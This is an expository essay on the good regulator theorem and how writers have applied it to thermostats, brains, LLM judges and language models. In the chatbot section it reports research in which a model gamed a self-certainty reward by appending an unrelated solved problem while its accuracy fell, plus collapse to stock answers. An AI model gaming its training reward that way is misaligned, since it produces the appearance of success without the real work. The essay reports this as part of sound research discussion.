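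Later summaries also blurred the difference between being a model and containing one. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Law of Regulatory Models* words the theorem as "must be (contain) a model". The same entry relates the theorem to a law, credited to Krippendorff, that a regulator must "be or have" a homomorphic representation of the system. A reader who learns the theorem from such a summary would naturally conclude that it describes a component of the regulator.

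### No forecasts

The theorem covers only a single round, in which a state occurs, the regulator acts and an outcome follows. If the round repeats, the regulator can use the same mapping each time without any memory of earlier rounds. By contrast, Richens and colleagues use "world model" to mean an approximation of how likely each next state is, given the current state and an action. An agent could use this to plan several steps ahead. The rule R = −S mod 3 specifies the regulator's response to the present state of the dial but implies nothing about the next state.

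Readers have nonetheless cited the theorem to support claims about predictive models. In one case that Thobani discusses, the psychologist Martin Seligman and colleagues used it to argue that the brain must build and use a model of its environment. They meant an internal representation that lets people form expectations and simulate possible futures.

Conant and Ashby remarked that their variables could depend on earlier events, so one might let S stand for a whole history of states and R for a whole series of actions. The theorem then applies, but it assumes the regulator has access to all of S. The regulator's first action may therefore depend on the last state in the history, so it has no need to predict future states. If each action can depend only on what has already happened, the regulator no longer has complete access to S and the theorem no longer covers it.

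In the pheasant example, the theorem leaves out much of what a real hunter has to do. If S includes where the bird will be when the shot arrives, the theorem's hunter already knows this and only has to point the gun there.

Prediction would matter on a dial where the regulator had to move before the disturbance did. Suppose the disturbance repeated the cycle 0, 1, 2 and the regulator couldn't see it. To keep the dial at 0, the regulator would need an internal part that stayed in step with the cycle, such as a counter that produced the actions 0, 2, 1 in turn. Most people would be willing to call this counter a small model of the disturbance. The 1970 theorem doesn't cover this case, because its regulator can always see S.

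### Does a thermostat contain a model?

The room thermostat often comes up in arguments about the theorem because it is obviously both a successful regulator and very simple. A basic thermostat switches the heating on at one temperature and off at a slightly higher one.

People who find no model in a thermostat point out that it only compares a reading with a setting and flips a switch. Its engineers could tell you what would happen if the heating ran for an hour, but no part of the thermostat contains that answer. People who do find a model reply that switching on a heater in a cold room makes sense only because heaters warm rooms. The engineers worked this out beforehand and built the result into the wiring, much as evolution built an amoeba's responses into its genes.

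Both sides describe the thermostat correctly. If someone crossed the wires so that the heating signal ran the air conditioner, the thermostat would keep cooling a freezing room, so its wiring does fit one arrangement of the world and not another. But the wiring reflects little more than the direction in which the heater moves the temperature. Richard Kennaway, who argues in the comments on *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* that the thermostat has no model, points out that doubling the heater's power would not change the thermostat's performance, except that it could cope with colder weather. The thermostat doesn't need to register how much heat it is adding.

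The disagreement is about what "model" means. People who say the thermostat has a model mean that it suitably matches responses to situations, which is close to the mapping in the theorem. People who deny this use the word for an internal representation of the house, or for something that predicts what the house will do. *Homunculomorphisms • 2* (2016), a reply to Baez's post, distinguishes a regulator's having "knowledge" of its system from its having that knowledge in the more specific form of a model. One could therefore say that the wiring embodies a little knowledge about heaters and still deny that the thermostat models anything.

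Even the theorem's own definition is hard to apply to the thermostat. Between its two switching temperatures, the heating may be on or off, depending on whether the room has been warming or cooling. The same temperature can go with either action, so there is no mapping from temperature to action unless we count the switch's position as part of the system's state.

A thermostat would need a predictor if it had no indoor thermometer. One commenter on Harwood's post imagines such a device, which measures the weather outside and calculates how long to run the heating. Kennaway replies that it would have to take account of the conductivity of the walls, the power of the heater, the temperature of adjoining rooms, and the heat given off by people and pets. This is cause-controlled regulation, which Conant and Ashby considered more advanced. The ordinary thermostat is error-controlled, and it doesn't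 need all that information because it keeps measuring the room temperature. Richens and colleagues recall the roboticist Rodney Brooks's proposal that the world is its own best model, and the ordinary thermostat is a very clear example of this.

Feedback can also control temperature much more precisely than household devices do. Kennaway describes a precision temperature controller that senses only the temperature and whose manual gives no sign of a model. It uses PID control, a standard method that sets the output from the present error, the accumulated past error and how fast the error is changing. Another commenter replied that the theorem concerns optimal regulators, and that PID control is not optimal in general. This reply defends the theorem but undermines the popular reading, which covers capable systems and not only optimal ones.

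A thermostat still has a model in one defensible sense. Virgo and colleagues adopt an as-if reading, in which an observer who treats the thermostat as trying to keep a room between 19°C and 25°C may also attribute beliefs about the room to it. The patterns in its behaviour that make this possible are real, but the beliefs depend on the observer's interpretation as much as on the thermostat, and a different observer might attribute different ones. The attributed model may also be trivial. This kind of claim doesn't predict that anyone will find a model inside the thermostat, so looking inside couldn't refute it.

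### Whose errors?

Conant and Ashby made several errors in describing their result. They put "every" in the title, although their first comment after the proof contradicts it. They also used "isomorphic" in the abstract, changed what the regulator can observe without mentioning it, and claimed that a model must have been built and that the brain must therefore have one. These errors do not affect the algebra.

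Conant and Ashby openly stated their entropy measure and their loose definition of a model, so it would be unfair to count either as a mistake. A reader who takes "good" to mean desirable, or "model" to mean a simulator, has missed those definitions. Readers are also responsible when they apply the theorem to systems that are merely capable, or read "be a model" as "contain a model", although the paper's abstract and closing remarks about the brain encourage this. The theorem covers only a single act, which limits its scope but leads to a mistake only when someone cites the theorem as evidence of foresight.

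Harwood, who worked through the proof in order to explain it, considers it a sound and neat theorem about random variables and entropy, worth knowing for anyone who studies agents in the abstract. But Harwood found it hard to learn what the theorem says. The paper had more than 1,700 citations, yet Harwood's admittedly incomplete search of control theory textbooks turned up no explanation of it, and a request for a rigorous proof on a question-and-answer site had gone unanswered for five years. In *Some Remarks on Regulator Theorems No One Asked For*, a graduate student at the University of Illinois, Conant's old university, reports asking a friend and a teacher about the related internal model principle from control theory. Neither recognised it. The student admits that the sample is skewed, but the story fits Harwood's experience that people cite the theorem far more often than they explain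 it.

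## Who has used the theorem to make claims about language models?

Few people have used the theorem to make claims about language models, at least in writing that mentions it. A search of papers, essays, podcasts and forum threads found two papers that clearly apply it to language models, one from June 2025 and one from October 2026. A paper from November 2026 answers an argument for machine consciousness that relies on the theorem, but names no one who makes it. Other cases surely exist, but writers who rely on the theorem have mostly been interested in brains, robots or regulation in general, and people who argue about world models in language models mostly don't use it.

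### Brains and robots

A commenter on *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* thought it would be sad if many people had cited the theorem because they believed the original paper's title without checking the proof. The citations Thobani collects from psychology, neuroscience and robotics suggest that this has happened.

In a 2013 paper, Martin Seligman and three co-authors used the theorem to argue that the brain must have a predictive model. The theorem does not show that a model must be predictive, but it matters to their argument because watching people imagine the future might show that the brain uses models, but not that it has to.

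In his 2020 advice for robotics students, Christopher Atkeson cites the theorem as showing that learning an optimal policy entails learning a model. This is nearly trivial in the theorem's sense of "model", because a policy that assigns one action to each state is a mapping from states to actions, which the theorem counts as a model. In robotics, however, a model usually predicts what will happen if the robot moves in a certain way, and engineers can use model-free methods to learn a policy without learning such a predictor.

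The cognitive scientist Steven Piantadosi cited the theorem in 2021 to support the claim that a good regulator must contain a model. Thobani reports that Piantadosi explains "model" as an isomorphism, in which the changes in the model somehow mirror the changes in its target. Conant and Ashby mentioned a definition like this, but their proof uses a much weaker one.

Thobani also lists works by Anil Seth, Lisa Feldman Barrett, Michael Graziano and others that cite the theorem, a related result, or both. Virgo and colleagues see the theorem's influence in a 2018 definition of "semantic information" by Artemy Kolchinsky and David Wolpert, and in some work on the free energy principle. According to this theory, associated with the neuroscientist Karl Friston, organisms act to keep their sensations unsurprising.

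The related result is the internal model principle, which Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham published in 1976. Many writers cite it together with the good regulator theorem, as though the two supported the same conclusion. In the version that Thobani examines, a controller must cancel disturbances from an outside source. Once it cancels them perfectly, it receives no further error signals and runs on its own. If one can also work out the source's starting state from the controller's history, each state of the source must correspond to a different state of the controller. The counter that stays in step with a repeating disturbance to the dial is a simple example.

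This notion of a model is stronger than Conant and Ashby's because it rules out a regulator that never changes. Thobani argues that it is still too weak. A bicycle's suspension spring has a different length for each height of the ground beneath the wheel, and with suitable definitions it meets the principle's conditions. Yet we would not normally think the spring contains an internal model of the terrain.

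### A robot in a greenhouse

A 2021 post on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, applies the theorem to a powerful intruder-detecting robot. The post is about symbol grounding, the problem of how a symbol inside a machine can stand for something outside it. Its author had earlier proposed that a symbol is grounded if it carries information about the feature of the world it stands for.

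The post describes a series of imaginary devices that guard a greenhouse against intruders. The simplest is an alarm that sounds when a circuit is broken. According to the post, the alarm models the circuit, not the greenhouse or the intruders, so it misses an intruder who leaves the circuit intact, and it sounds when something else breaks the circuit. The most powerful device is a superintelligent robot, which the post concludes must be able to model all the ways intruders might try to fool it.

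The post gets this far by openly loosening the theorem. It mentions the mathematical caveats, explains that "good" includes being as simple as possible, and then gives an informal version that replaces "good" with "decent" and "be" with "include". This informal version is the popular reading, and nobody has derived it from Conant and Ashby's proof. A later edit to the post recommends Wentworth's reappraisal.

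Part of the conclusion doesn't need the theorem. If a robot raises the alarm when there is an intruder, and only then, the alarm carries information about intruders, and if intruders try many tricks, the robot must respond correctly to each one. Both points follow from what it means to detect intruders reliably. The further claim that the robot does this by modelling the world internally does need support, which the theorem cannot provide. In practice, a robot that could deal with unfamiliar tricks would very probably need some kind of model, because nobody could list all the tricks in advance, but the 1970 proof does not consider this problem.

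### A reason to expect world models

The first clear use of the theorem to make a claim about language models is in the introduction to an experimental paper, *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025). Tehenan, Moya and colleagues investigate whether a language model given sentences such as "The cup is above the table" represents where the objects are. They call it an open question whether language models merely imitate the statistics of text, but write that there are "theoretical reasons to expect" internal world models in them. The main reason they give is that a system that interacts optimally with an environment would come to encode a model of it, for which they cite Conant and Ashby, and Francis and Wonham. They then cite a newer theorem, published by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt in 2024, for the claim that an internal model is a condition for optimal behaviour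 "under certain constraints".

The summary is more careful than many because it keeps the word "optimal" and mentions constraints. But it leaves out the condition that the regulator be as simple as possible, and the word "encode" suggests that something is stored inside the system, which the theorem does not require.

The paper also uses "model" in three senses. Its introduction defines world models as internal representations of an environment's dynamics that an agent can use to simulate and predict. In their experiments, Tehenan and colleagues look for a representation of static positions, and they say explicitly that they do not study movement or other changes over time. The theorem they cite is about a mapping from states to actions. So even if the theorem applied to language models, it would not imply that they represent static positions, and the experiments do not test for everything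 in the introduction's definition.

Tehenan and colleagues cite Conant and Ashby's theorem, but their definitions, methods and results don't depend on it. They support their conclusion by reading object positions from a network's internal activity and altering that activity to change the network's answers. The citation could mislead readers into thinking that mathematicians had already shown what the experiments would find.

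### A language model that marks other models' work

Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), who work at a company called Hosho, use cybernetics much more extensively in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*. They study language models that act as judges. Developers often use one language model to check another's answers because people cannot read them all. When the model being checked revises its answer in response to the judge's criticisms, the judge is helping to steer it, so Kumar and colleagues treat the judge as a regulator.

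One of their examples involves an assistant that answers questions from retrieved documents. A user asked what it costs on average to add a second floor to a house. The assistant retrieved three passages and replied that they did not contain enough information to determine the cost, although one gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot. A judge given only the answer identified no problems in three separate runs. It identified the mistake when it was also given the passages.

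Kumar and colleagues explain this with Ashby's distinction between regulators that respond to a disturbance and regulators that respond only to its effects. A judge that sees only the answer is the second kind. They also use the good regulator theorem, which they first state as the claim that an optimal regulator "must contain a model". They then acknowledge that the theorem is more specific than its title, and describe the model as a way of sorting situations into groups that can receive the same response.

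To apply this to judges, let w be everything that an answer was supposed to respect, such as the retrieved passages, and let y be the answer. Let a(y, w) record whether the answer is acceptable. A mapping h, which sorts the possible values of w into groups, is adequate if

h(w) = h(w′) implies a(y, w) = a(y, w′) for every y.

The judge may treat two sets of passages alike only if every answer would deserve the same verdict with either set. It must distinguish passages that give no cost from passages that give a range, because the answer "the cost could not be determined" is right only for the first.

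This requirement is sensible, but it doesn't depend on Conant and Ashby's proof. Any judge that gives the same verdict in two situations that call for different verdicts must be wrong in at least one of them, whether or not its rule minimises entropy. The related point that later processing cannot recover information missing from the judge's input follows from the data-processing inequality in information theory.

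A table in the paper lists Ashby's requirements for a regulator and how far a typical language-model judge meets them. It marks "a model of the system" as "absent". This is the closest any of these works comes to using the theorem in reverse, to argue that a language model lacks something it needs. But the experiments listed beside the entry change what a judge or an agent receives, for example by substituting an irrelevant document for the right one, and do not test whether the language model has a model inside it. By the paper's own account, a judge that sees only the answer still follows a mapping, so in that sense it has a model, though an inadequate one that merges situations it should separate.

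On a benchmark in which judges check claims against source documents, three judges scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the documents, where 0.5 is chance, and between 0.775 and 0.795 with them. In another experiment, language models revised their answers to follow a set of instructions more closely. The answers met 84% of the requirements before revision, 70% after the models acted on complaints from a judge that had not seen the instructions, and 87% after the models were told to revise but given no complaints.

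Before the experiments, Kumar and colleagues wrote down 37 predictions, which they divided into 83 clauses, each with a numerical bar for success. Of the 81 clauses they tested, 32 met their bar and 50 went in the predicted direction. Most of the quantitative predictions they drew from the theory failed. For instance, they expected some measures of information, such as how uncertain the answer to a question was (its entropy), to correlate with their results on individual items. They set bars of 0.15 to 0.30 for these correlations, but the results were between −0.10 and 0.02, partly because most questions were at the top of their entropy scale.

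The predictions that held were mainly qualitative, such as that judges do better when they can see the source. Kumar and colleagues say that they used cybernetics to decide where to look, but that their findings rest on the measurements. The failed predictions do not count against the 1970 proof either, because it gives no numbers for language-model judges. Those predictions came from a wider set of ideas, including Ashby's work on variety and channels of communication. The paper takes vocabulary from the theorem, but its argument rests on other results.

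A forum commenter has also suggested that a test of a language model is a regulator, with "pass" as the desired outcome when the model has the property being tested. The commenter infers that tests of complex abilities will need increasingly realistic environments. That may well be true, but the theorem would not establish it, because an optimal regulator can respond to a complicated system in a very simple way.

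### Machine consciousness

*From Maps to Metabolism*, by J. Mark Bishop and S. J. Nasuto, opposes the idea that AI systems, including large language models, could be conscious just by performing the right computation. A footnote describes an argument for the opposing view that uses the good regulator theorem. According to this argument, any system sophisticated enough to regulate its environment must contain an internal model, and containing a model is enough for some form of cognition or experience. The footnote presents this as something people sometimes argue, but gives no example.

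Bishop and Nasuto reply that although regulation requires an internal model, not just any model is enough for consciousness. A thermostat regulates the temperature of a room and, they say, contains a model of it in the relevant sense, yet nobody concludes that it is conscious. On their view, experience depends on the way a living thing maintains itself.

Their reply works, but they concede more than they need to. The argument they describe relies on two senses of "model". Conant and Ashby's mapping is easy to find in a successful regulator, or at least a simple one, but few people would think that it makes anything conscious. A rich internal simulation of the world might seem more relevant to consciousness, but the theorem does not show that a regulator has one. An opponent of the argument can therefore reject its first step as well as its second.

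This argument depends on the theorem more than the one in Tehenan and colleagues' paper does, because without the theorem there is no reason to believe that every sophisticated regulator has an internal model. It therefore fails if the popular reading of the theorem fails. It is hard to say how many people the argument persuades. Bishop and Nasuto discuss only one defender of conscious language models at length, Richard Dawkins, who concluded in a May 2026 essay that Anthropic's Claude was conscious. By their account, Dawkins relied on the subtlety and intelligence of Claude's conversation, not on a theorem about regulators.

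Ruffini connects regulators with a theory of consciousness in which an agent persists by learning compact models of its world and planning with them. But Ruffini develops a different theorem, so this is not an example of the argument in the footnote.

### Similar conclusions from other sources

Some writing about AI repeats the popular reading without discussing language models. *A "Good" Regulator May Provide a World Model for Intelligent Systems* (2025) presents the theorem as the claim that a regulator must contain a good approximation of its system. One of its examples is Daisyworld, James Lovelock's imaginary planet on which black and white daisies keep the temperature steady by absorbing or reflecting sunlight. If the daisies count as a world model, the term covers systems with no part that predicts anything. This is a legitimate way to use the term, but a claim that language models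 have world models in this sense would not be very informative.

The undated web essay *Every Good Regulator Must Be a Model* lists four things that the theorem does not show, beginning with the claim that every optimal regulator is a model. It also explains that the paper's "model" is just a mapping from states to actions. Its author has clearly worked through the proof, but the essay soon concludes that the brain must be modelling its environment, and presents this "as a theorem", without taking these qualifications into account.

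The same essay describes the 2025 result by Richens and colleagues as essentially the same theorem, restated for agents with goals. Richens and colleagues disagree. They see their theorem as showing that an agent has learned to predict how its environment evolves, and they do not regard a deterministic policy as meaningful evidence of a model. Kumar and colleagues also cite the newer result as independent of Conant and Ashby's. A writer can therefore cite Richens and colleagues in support of world models without relying on Conant and Ashby. Other arguments about neural networks rely on Wentworth's repaired version of the theorem, whose assumptions also differ from the original's.

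One of the main theoretical arguments about world models in next-token predictors comes from a different field than the good regulator theorem and does not depend on it. In episode 36 of the podcast AXRP (2024), an interview with Adam Shai and Paul Riechers, the argument starts from a 2001 paper by Cosma Shalizi and James Crutchfield. A corollary in that paper implies that a system that predicts the next token as well as possible also predicts the entire future as well as possible. Because the corollary is already about prediction, applying it to language models does not require an analogy between them and a regulator such as a hunter or a control tower.

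The idea sometimes appears without the theorem, as in the *Joscha Bach* episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast. Bach, a cognitive scientist, says that as control systems become more complex, a controller with a complicated enough task, enough capacity and enough feedback from its sensors will have the task of modeling the whole universe it is in, including itself. This sounds like the popular reading of the theorem, and Bach may have been influenced by cybernetics, but he is describing what agents are, and his conditions about capacity and feedback do not appear in the 1970 proof.

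The 1970 paper has also influenced people who do not accept that its conclusion applies to neural networks. Li and colleagues say that its spirit has inspired many researchers, and its idea that a model is an isomorphism is an important reference point for their own definition of a world model. They nonetheless find the theorem of little immediate use for neural networks, because its premises are very unlikely to hold in real settings. The 1970 paper seems to have encouraged people to ask whether a successful system must model its world, and given them some terms for discussing the question, but it seems to have contributed little to the evidence about language models.

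### The theorem in reverse

If every good regulator must be a model, then a system that is not a model cannot be a good regulator. One could use this to argue that language models will never act reliably because they lack world models. Critics of language models make similar claims, but the prominent examples are not based on the theorem.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Generative AI’s crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models*, argues that the lack of world models is central to understanding why language models fail. His reason is that developers have mostly hoped intelligence would emerge from statistical analysis of large amounts of data, without the laborious work of creating explicit models of who did what to whom. Marcus wants something like a database that one could point to. The theorem would not help him, because a regulator can satisfy it without any explicit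 data structure.

*Agentic Cognitive Depth* (2026) is about agents, which are language models that use tools and carry out tasks. It lists seven components of a world model that an agent needs to act reliably, including models of the task, of other agents and of what each tool does. Current agents have some of these only implicitly, spread over prompts, network weights, stored documents and the code that controls the agent, which makes them hard to inspect or update. The paper supports its recommendation with work in cognitive science and reinforcement learning, including systems that plan by simulating possible actions. The good regulator theorem would again add nothing, since it doesn't distinguish explicit from implicit models.

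The essay *LLMs aren't world models* (2025) argues from examples. In one, its author plays deliberately weak chess moves against a language model, because the language model will have seen the standard opening moves a million times but not these. This is a reasonable way to look for weaknesses, since a player who understands the board should have no special trouble with unfamiliar positions. But the essay infers the absence of a model from poor performance. The popular reading of the theorem, even if it were true, would only let us infer a model from good performance, or poor performance from the absence of a model. A system might have a model and still perform badly because it fails to use it, as the network with an accurate map of Manhattan did on unusual routes.

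Conant and Ashby's actual result is very weak when used in reverse. It implies only that if a regulator's actions are not a function of the system's state, then the regulator is not both optimal and as simple as possible. The regulator may still be optimal, as the coin-tossing regulator of the dial was.

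## Does a language model meet the theorem's conditions?

To apply the theorem to a language model, we have to decide what counts as the system, the regulator and the outcome. In the comments on *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, Wentworth says the same about his own version of the result, and adds that the choice will differ between network designs. The choice also depends on what people use the network for. A model that only predicts text, a chatbot, and an agent that carries out tasks may be nearly identical inside, but they affect the world in different ways. The table gives the most natural choices for each.

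| | Text predictor | Chatbot | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| System, S | the text so far, or whatever produced it | the user's request and situation | the files, programs and people involved in the task |
| Regulator's action, R | probabilities for the next token | the reply | commands, edits and messages |
| Outcome, Z | the token that comes next | the reply, or its effect on the user | how the task ends |
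| Does it see all of S? | only if S is the text so far | no | no |
| Do its actions change Z? | no | yes | yes |
| Does it minimise H(Z)? | only because it cannot change it | no | roughly, if one ending counts as success |
| Is it optimal? | near the lowest possible loss, a different measure | no | no |
| Is it free of leftover randomness? | yes | usually not | usually not |

### A predictor doesn't change the text

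In next-token training, the obvious candidate for Z is the token that comes next in the document. The document exists before training begins, so the network's probabilities can't change that token. H(Z) is therefore the same for every network, and every network minimises it. By Conant and Ashby's definition, even a program that gives all tokens the same probability is then an optimal regulator of text.

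We could instead let Z be the network's score. The usual score for a token is its surprise, −log₂ q, where q is the probability the network gave that token. The surprise depends on both the text and the network's action, as the theorem requires. However, the theorem's regulator makes its outcome predictable, whereas training makes the surprise small. A program that gives each of 50,000 tokens the same probability always has a surprise of about 15.6 bits, so H(Z) is zero and the program is again optimal. A good language model's surprise varies from token to token, so by this standard it is a worse regulator than that program.

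Wentworth proposed adding coin tosses to the outcome to handle utilities in general. Doing so here could make H(Z) lower for good predictors than for bad ones, but the 1970 proof doesn't cover outcomes that include coin tosses.

The choice of S is also a problem. If S is the text so far, the network receives all of it and always computes the same probabilities from the same text. Its action is then a function of S, as the theorem concludes. But the same is true of an untrained network with random weights, so this doesn't depend on the network performing well. If S includes the next token, the theorem assumes the regulator has access to that token, which leaves nothing to predict. If S is the writer, or the events the writer describes, the network doesn't receive S as input, so the proof doesn't apply.

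A language model's predictions do eventually affect text, but this doesn't turn predicting a finished document into regulation. Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov (2023), in *Predictive Minds*, pointed out that people publish what language models write, carry out plans the models suggest, and feed the output into other software. Some of the results end up on the internet, and so in the training data of later models. In principle, a model could therefore reduce its prediction errors by making the world more predictable. At the time, this loop was mostly open, because developers trained a new generation only about once a year and little of what earlier models had done fed back into it. The loop still matters for what future models might learn to do.

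### Surprise and entropy

The average surprise over a body of text is called the cross-entropy loss, and next-token training reduces it. It is easy to confuse with H(Z), since both are in bits and both have "entropy" in their names. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) uses an exact identity for the loss, which in standard notation is

loss = H(Y|X) + D(p‖q).

Here Y is the next token and X is the text before it. H(Y|X) is the uncertainty about Y that remains once X is known. D(p‖q) measures how far the network's probabilities, q, are from the true ones, p, on average. It is never negative, and it is zero only when p and q agree. A better network has a smaller D(p‖q) but the same H(Y|X), because H(Y|X) depends only on the text. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) calls H(Y|X) the irreducible floor. A regulator, by contrast, lowers the entropy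 of an outcome by helping to cause it.

Imagine a language in which every sentence has two words. Half of the sentences begin with "clouds" and half with "clear". After "clouds", the next word is "rain" with probability 0.9 and "sun" with probability 0.1, and after "clear" the probabilities are reversed. Someone counts the sentences in a large sample and writes the frequencies in a table with two rows. The average surprise of a predictor that uses this table is

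−0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.469 bits a word.

This equals H(Y|X), the uncertainty in the text itself, so no predictor can do better. A predictor that ignores the first word and gives "rain" and "sun" equal probabilities has an average loss of one bit. A more confident predictor, which raises 0.9 to 0.99, also does worse than the table, at about 0.68 bits, because its loss is large when the less likely word appears.

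Now suppose a program could choose the second word instead of predicting it. It could bring that word's entropy, H(Z), to its minimum of zero by writing "rain" every time, whatever the first word was. But predicting "rain" with certainty in the original sentences would give an infinite surprise whenever the next word was "sun".

The two-row table assigns one pair of probabilities to each first word, so it is a mapping and counts as a "model" in the 1970 sense. Without the first word, there is one bit of uncertainty about the second, and the table reduces this by 0.531 bits. But we can learn very little from the table about where the sentences came from. They might be weather reports, or somebody might be drawing slips of paper from two bags, one with nine "rain" slips and one "sun" slip, the other with the numbers reversed. The best table is the same in both cases, and nothing in it corresponds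 to air pressure or to a bag.

Real text is too varied for a table like this. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ possible sequences of just ten tokens, so a language model has to predict what follows passages that nobody has counted. This is a good reason to expect the model to contain more than a list of frequencies. But this reasoning depends on networks and training data being limited in size, whereas the 1970 theorem sets no limit on the size of a regulator.

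Current models are fairly close to the irreducible loss. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) estimates this loss at about 0.593 bits per byte, in a test with 512-byte contexts, by extrapolating from the losses of publicly released models. Kimi-K2-Base, the best model measured under those settings, reached 0.638. The gap is about 7%, but it adds up to some 44 bits over a thousand bytes of text. The irreducible loss is an estimate because nobody knows the true probabilities of human writing.

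### A chatbot that always gives the same answer

A chatbot adds each token it writes to its own input, so it affects the text it works on, and its replies affect the people who read them. If Z is the reply, a chatbot could minimise H(Z) by giving the same reply to every question.

Training that rewards a language model for confidence or consistency can push it in this direction. In *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025) trained models on mathematics problems without showing them the right answers. They rewarded "self-certainty", which is high when a model's next-token probabilities are far from equal. A model with about three billion parameters improved from 67% to 79% on one set of school mathematics problems and from 54% to 61% on a harder set. But when they instead rewarded low entropy directly, the result was what they call "catastrophic collapse".

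Even self-certainty failed as a training signal when a frozen copy of the original model supplied the scores. The model in training learned to end its answer with an unrelated problem that it had already solved, which raised its certainty score while its accuracy fell. Zhao and colleagues prevented this by updating the scorer along with the model. Confidence can be a useful guide for a model that already has relevant knowledge, but it can also rise without any gain in accuracy.

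Other experiments reward a model for giving the same answer to a question across several attempts. In *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026), a small model answered 64 ten-option multiple-choice questions and came to choose the same letter for most of them. If the right answers were spread evenly over the ten letters, such a model would score about 10%.

*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) describes a model that learned to write an essentially random string of tokens followed by a stock final answer that hardly depended on the question. Whether this model is a good regulator depends on the choice of Z, which the theorem does not specify. H(Z) is very low if Z is the final answer, which makes the model an excellent regulator, but very high if Z is the whole reply, which makes it a terrible one.

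Developers normally train chatbots by rewarding replies that people prefer or that pass some check, not by minimising the entropy of the replies. Such training often makes replies less varied anyway, and *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that this follows from maximising the average reward. Developers commonly treat the loss of variety as a fault, and counter it by penalising the model for moving too far from its earlier probabilities or by adjusting how randomly it picks tokens.

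It would be more reasonable to let Z be whether the user gets a correct answer. Chatbots are at least meant to control that outcome, but they seldom have all the information that determines it. Kumar and colleagues gave two language models questions with varying amounts of the relevant source material. With none, the models answered 32% and 45% of the questions correctly. With half of it they reached 78% and 81%, and with all of it 93% and 95%. Irrelevant material reduced both to about 20%. The theorem assumes the regulator has complete access to S, so it doesn't account for differences in available information, which greatly affected accuracy here.

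Chatbots also usually pick tokens with some randomness, so the same question can get differently worded replies. If all of them are correct, the variation is harmless, and the chatbot resembles the dial regulator that tossed a coin between two equally good actions. The theorem doesn't show that such a regulator is a model. A developer can remove the variation by always choosing the most probable token, but that makes the reply a function of the prompt whether the chatbot is good or bad.

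### An agent that repairs a program

Agents fit the theorem's conditions best. Suppose a company asks an agent to repair a faulty program. S is the state of the code and the computer, R is the agent's edits and commands, and Z is whether the program works at the end. The agent's actions change Z. The company wants the program to work every time, so a low H(Z) is close to what it means by success, except that an agent that reliably fails also has a low H(Z).

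However, the agent sees only part of S. It may have to open many files before it finds the fault, and some relevant facts, such as what the program's users expect, may not be in any file. Its edits also change the code, so the probabilities of later states depend on its earlier edits, whereas the proof assumes that p(S) is fixed.

We can avoid the second difficulty by treating the whole job as a single round. S is then the state of the code at the start, and R is the entire sequence of edits and commands. This makes p(S) independent of the agent, but it makes the problem of access worse. In the theorem, even the regulator's first command can depend on all of S, including the location of the fault. The regulator therefore needs only a list that pairs each possible fault with a repair, whereas an actual agent spends much of its effort finding the fault.

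Agents also rely heavily on feedback. They run a test, read the error message and try something else. In 2023, Kulveit and colleagues thought language models mostly lacked a tight loop between acting and perceiving the effects, but agents now have one within each task. Feedback lets an agent succeed without predicting the result of every edit, just as a thermostat can succeed without predicting the weather. Wentworth remarks that the theorem is trivial for feedback control. If a deterministic regulator's only input is S, its actions are a function of S however badly it performs.

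### Can the conditions hold approximately?

Li and colleagues judge the theorem's premises "highly unlikely to hold in real-world settings", including for neural networks, but they don't say which premises they mean. Exact optimality is probably one, since they note elsewhere that neural networks rarely compute any task perfectly. The chatbot and the agent support their judgement. The predictor has a different problem, which is that with some choices of S and Z it meets the conditions whether or not it predicts well.

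A defender can reply that idealised theories are useful even when their conditions aren't fully met, as the theory of frictionless motion is for a sledge on ice. The theorem may describe an ideal regulator that real systems come to resemble as they improve. One commenter on Wentworth's post makes a similar argument about the repaired version of the theorem, saying that training gradually favours the parts of a network that make nearly optimal decisions, and that these parts store more and more of the information that has mattered to performance so far. Wentworth called the sketch basically correct, though each application would still need careful work to identify the system, regulator and outcome.

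This is a serious reply, because exact theorems often have approximate versions. We can use the theory of frictionless motion for the sledge because we can calculate the effect of a little friction. An approximate good regulator theorem would need a similar calculation. It would have to define "nearly optimal" and "nearly a mapping", and prove that a regulator within a certain distance of the optimum must be within a certain distance of a mapping. It would also have to allow for harmless randomness, incomplete access to S and outcomes that depend partly on chance. Conant and Ashby's proof does none of this, and shows only that a regulator with any harmful variation could do better, without calculating how much better.

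For harmful variation, the missing calculation is short. Suppose H(Z) is within ε bits of its minimum, and that in state s the regulator sometimes produces outcome z₁ and sometimes z₂. Let z₂ be the less probable of the two overall, and let Δ be the probability that s occurs and the regulator produces z₂. If the regulator always produced z₁ in those cases, H(Z) would fall by at least 2.9Δ² bits, as one finds by adding up the rate of change in the original proof. It can't fall by more than ε, so

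Δ ≤ 0.59√ε.

As ε approaches zero, so does Δ, which gives us the original lemma. But Δ can never exceed the probability of s, so the limit has no effect on rare states. If ε is 0.01 bits, for example, the limit is about 0.06, which excludes nothing in a state that occurs less than 5% of the time. A sharper calculation would exclude more, because the penalty for rare mistakes is often larger than this minimum. But the penalty for mistakes in a single state still shrinks towards zero as the state becomes rarer, and almost every long passage that a language model receives is extremely rare. Richens and colleagues allow for a failure rate from the start in their newer theorem, and they similarly find that an imperfect agent need not have learned about improbable changes in its environment.

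There is already a different result that doesn't require an optimal regulator. *When bits of optimization imply bits of modeling* explains a theorem that Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd published in 2004. It compares a regulator with "blind" ones, whose actions are independent of the state:

entropy removed ≤ most that a blind regulator could remove + I(S; R).

I(S; R) is the mutual information between state and action, the number of bits the action carries about the state. On the original dial, a blind regulator can't remove any entropy. The regulator that takes a wrong action one time in a hundred when S = 1 reduces the entropy from 1.5 bits to about 0.025, so its actions must carry at least about 1.475 bits about S. If we add the reset action, a blind regulator can remove all the entropy, and the inequality no longer requires its actions to carry any information about S.

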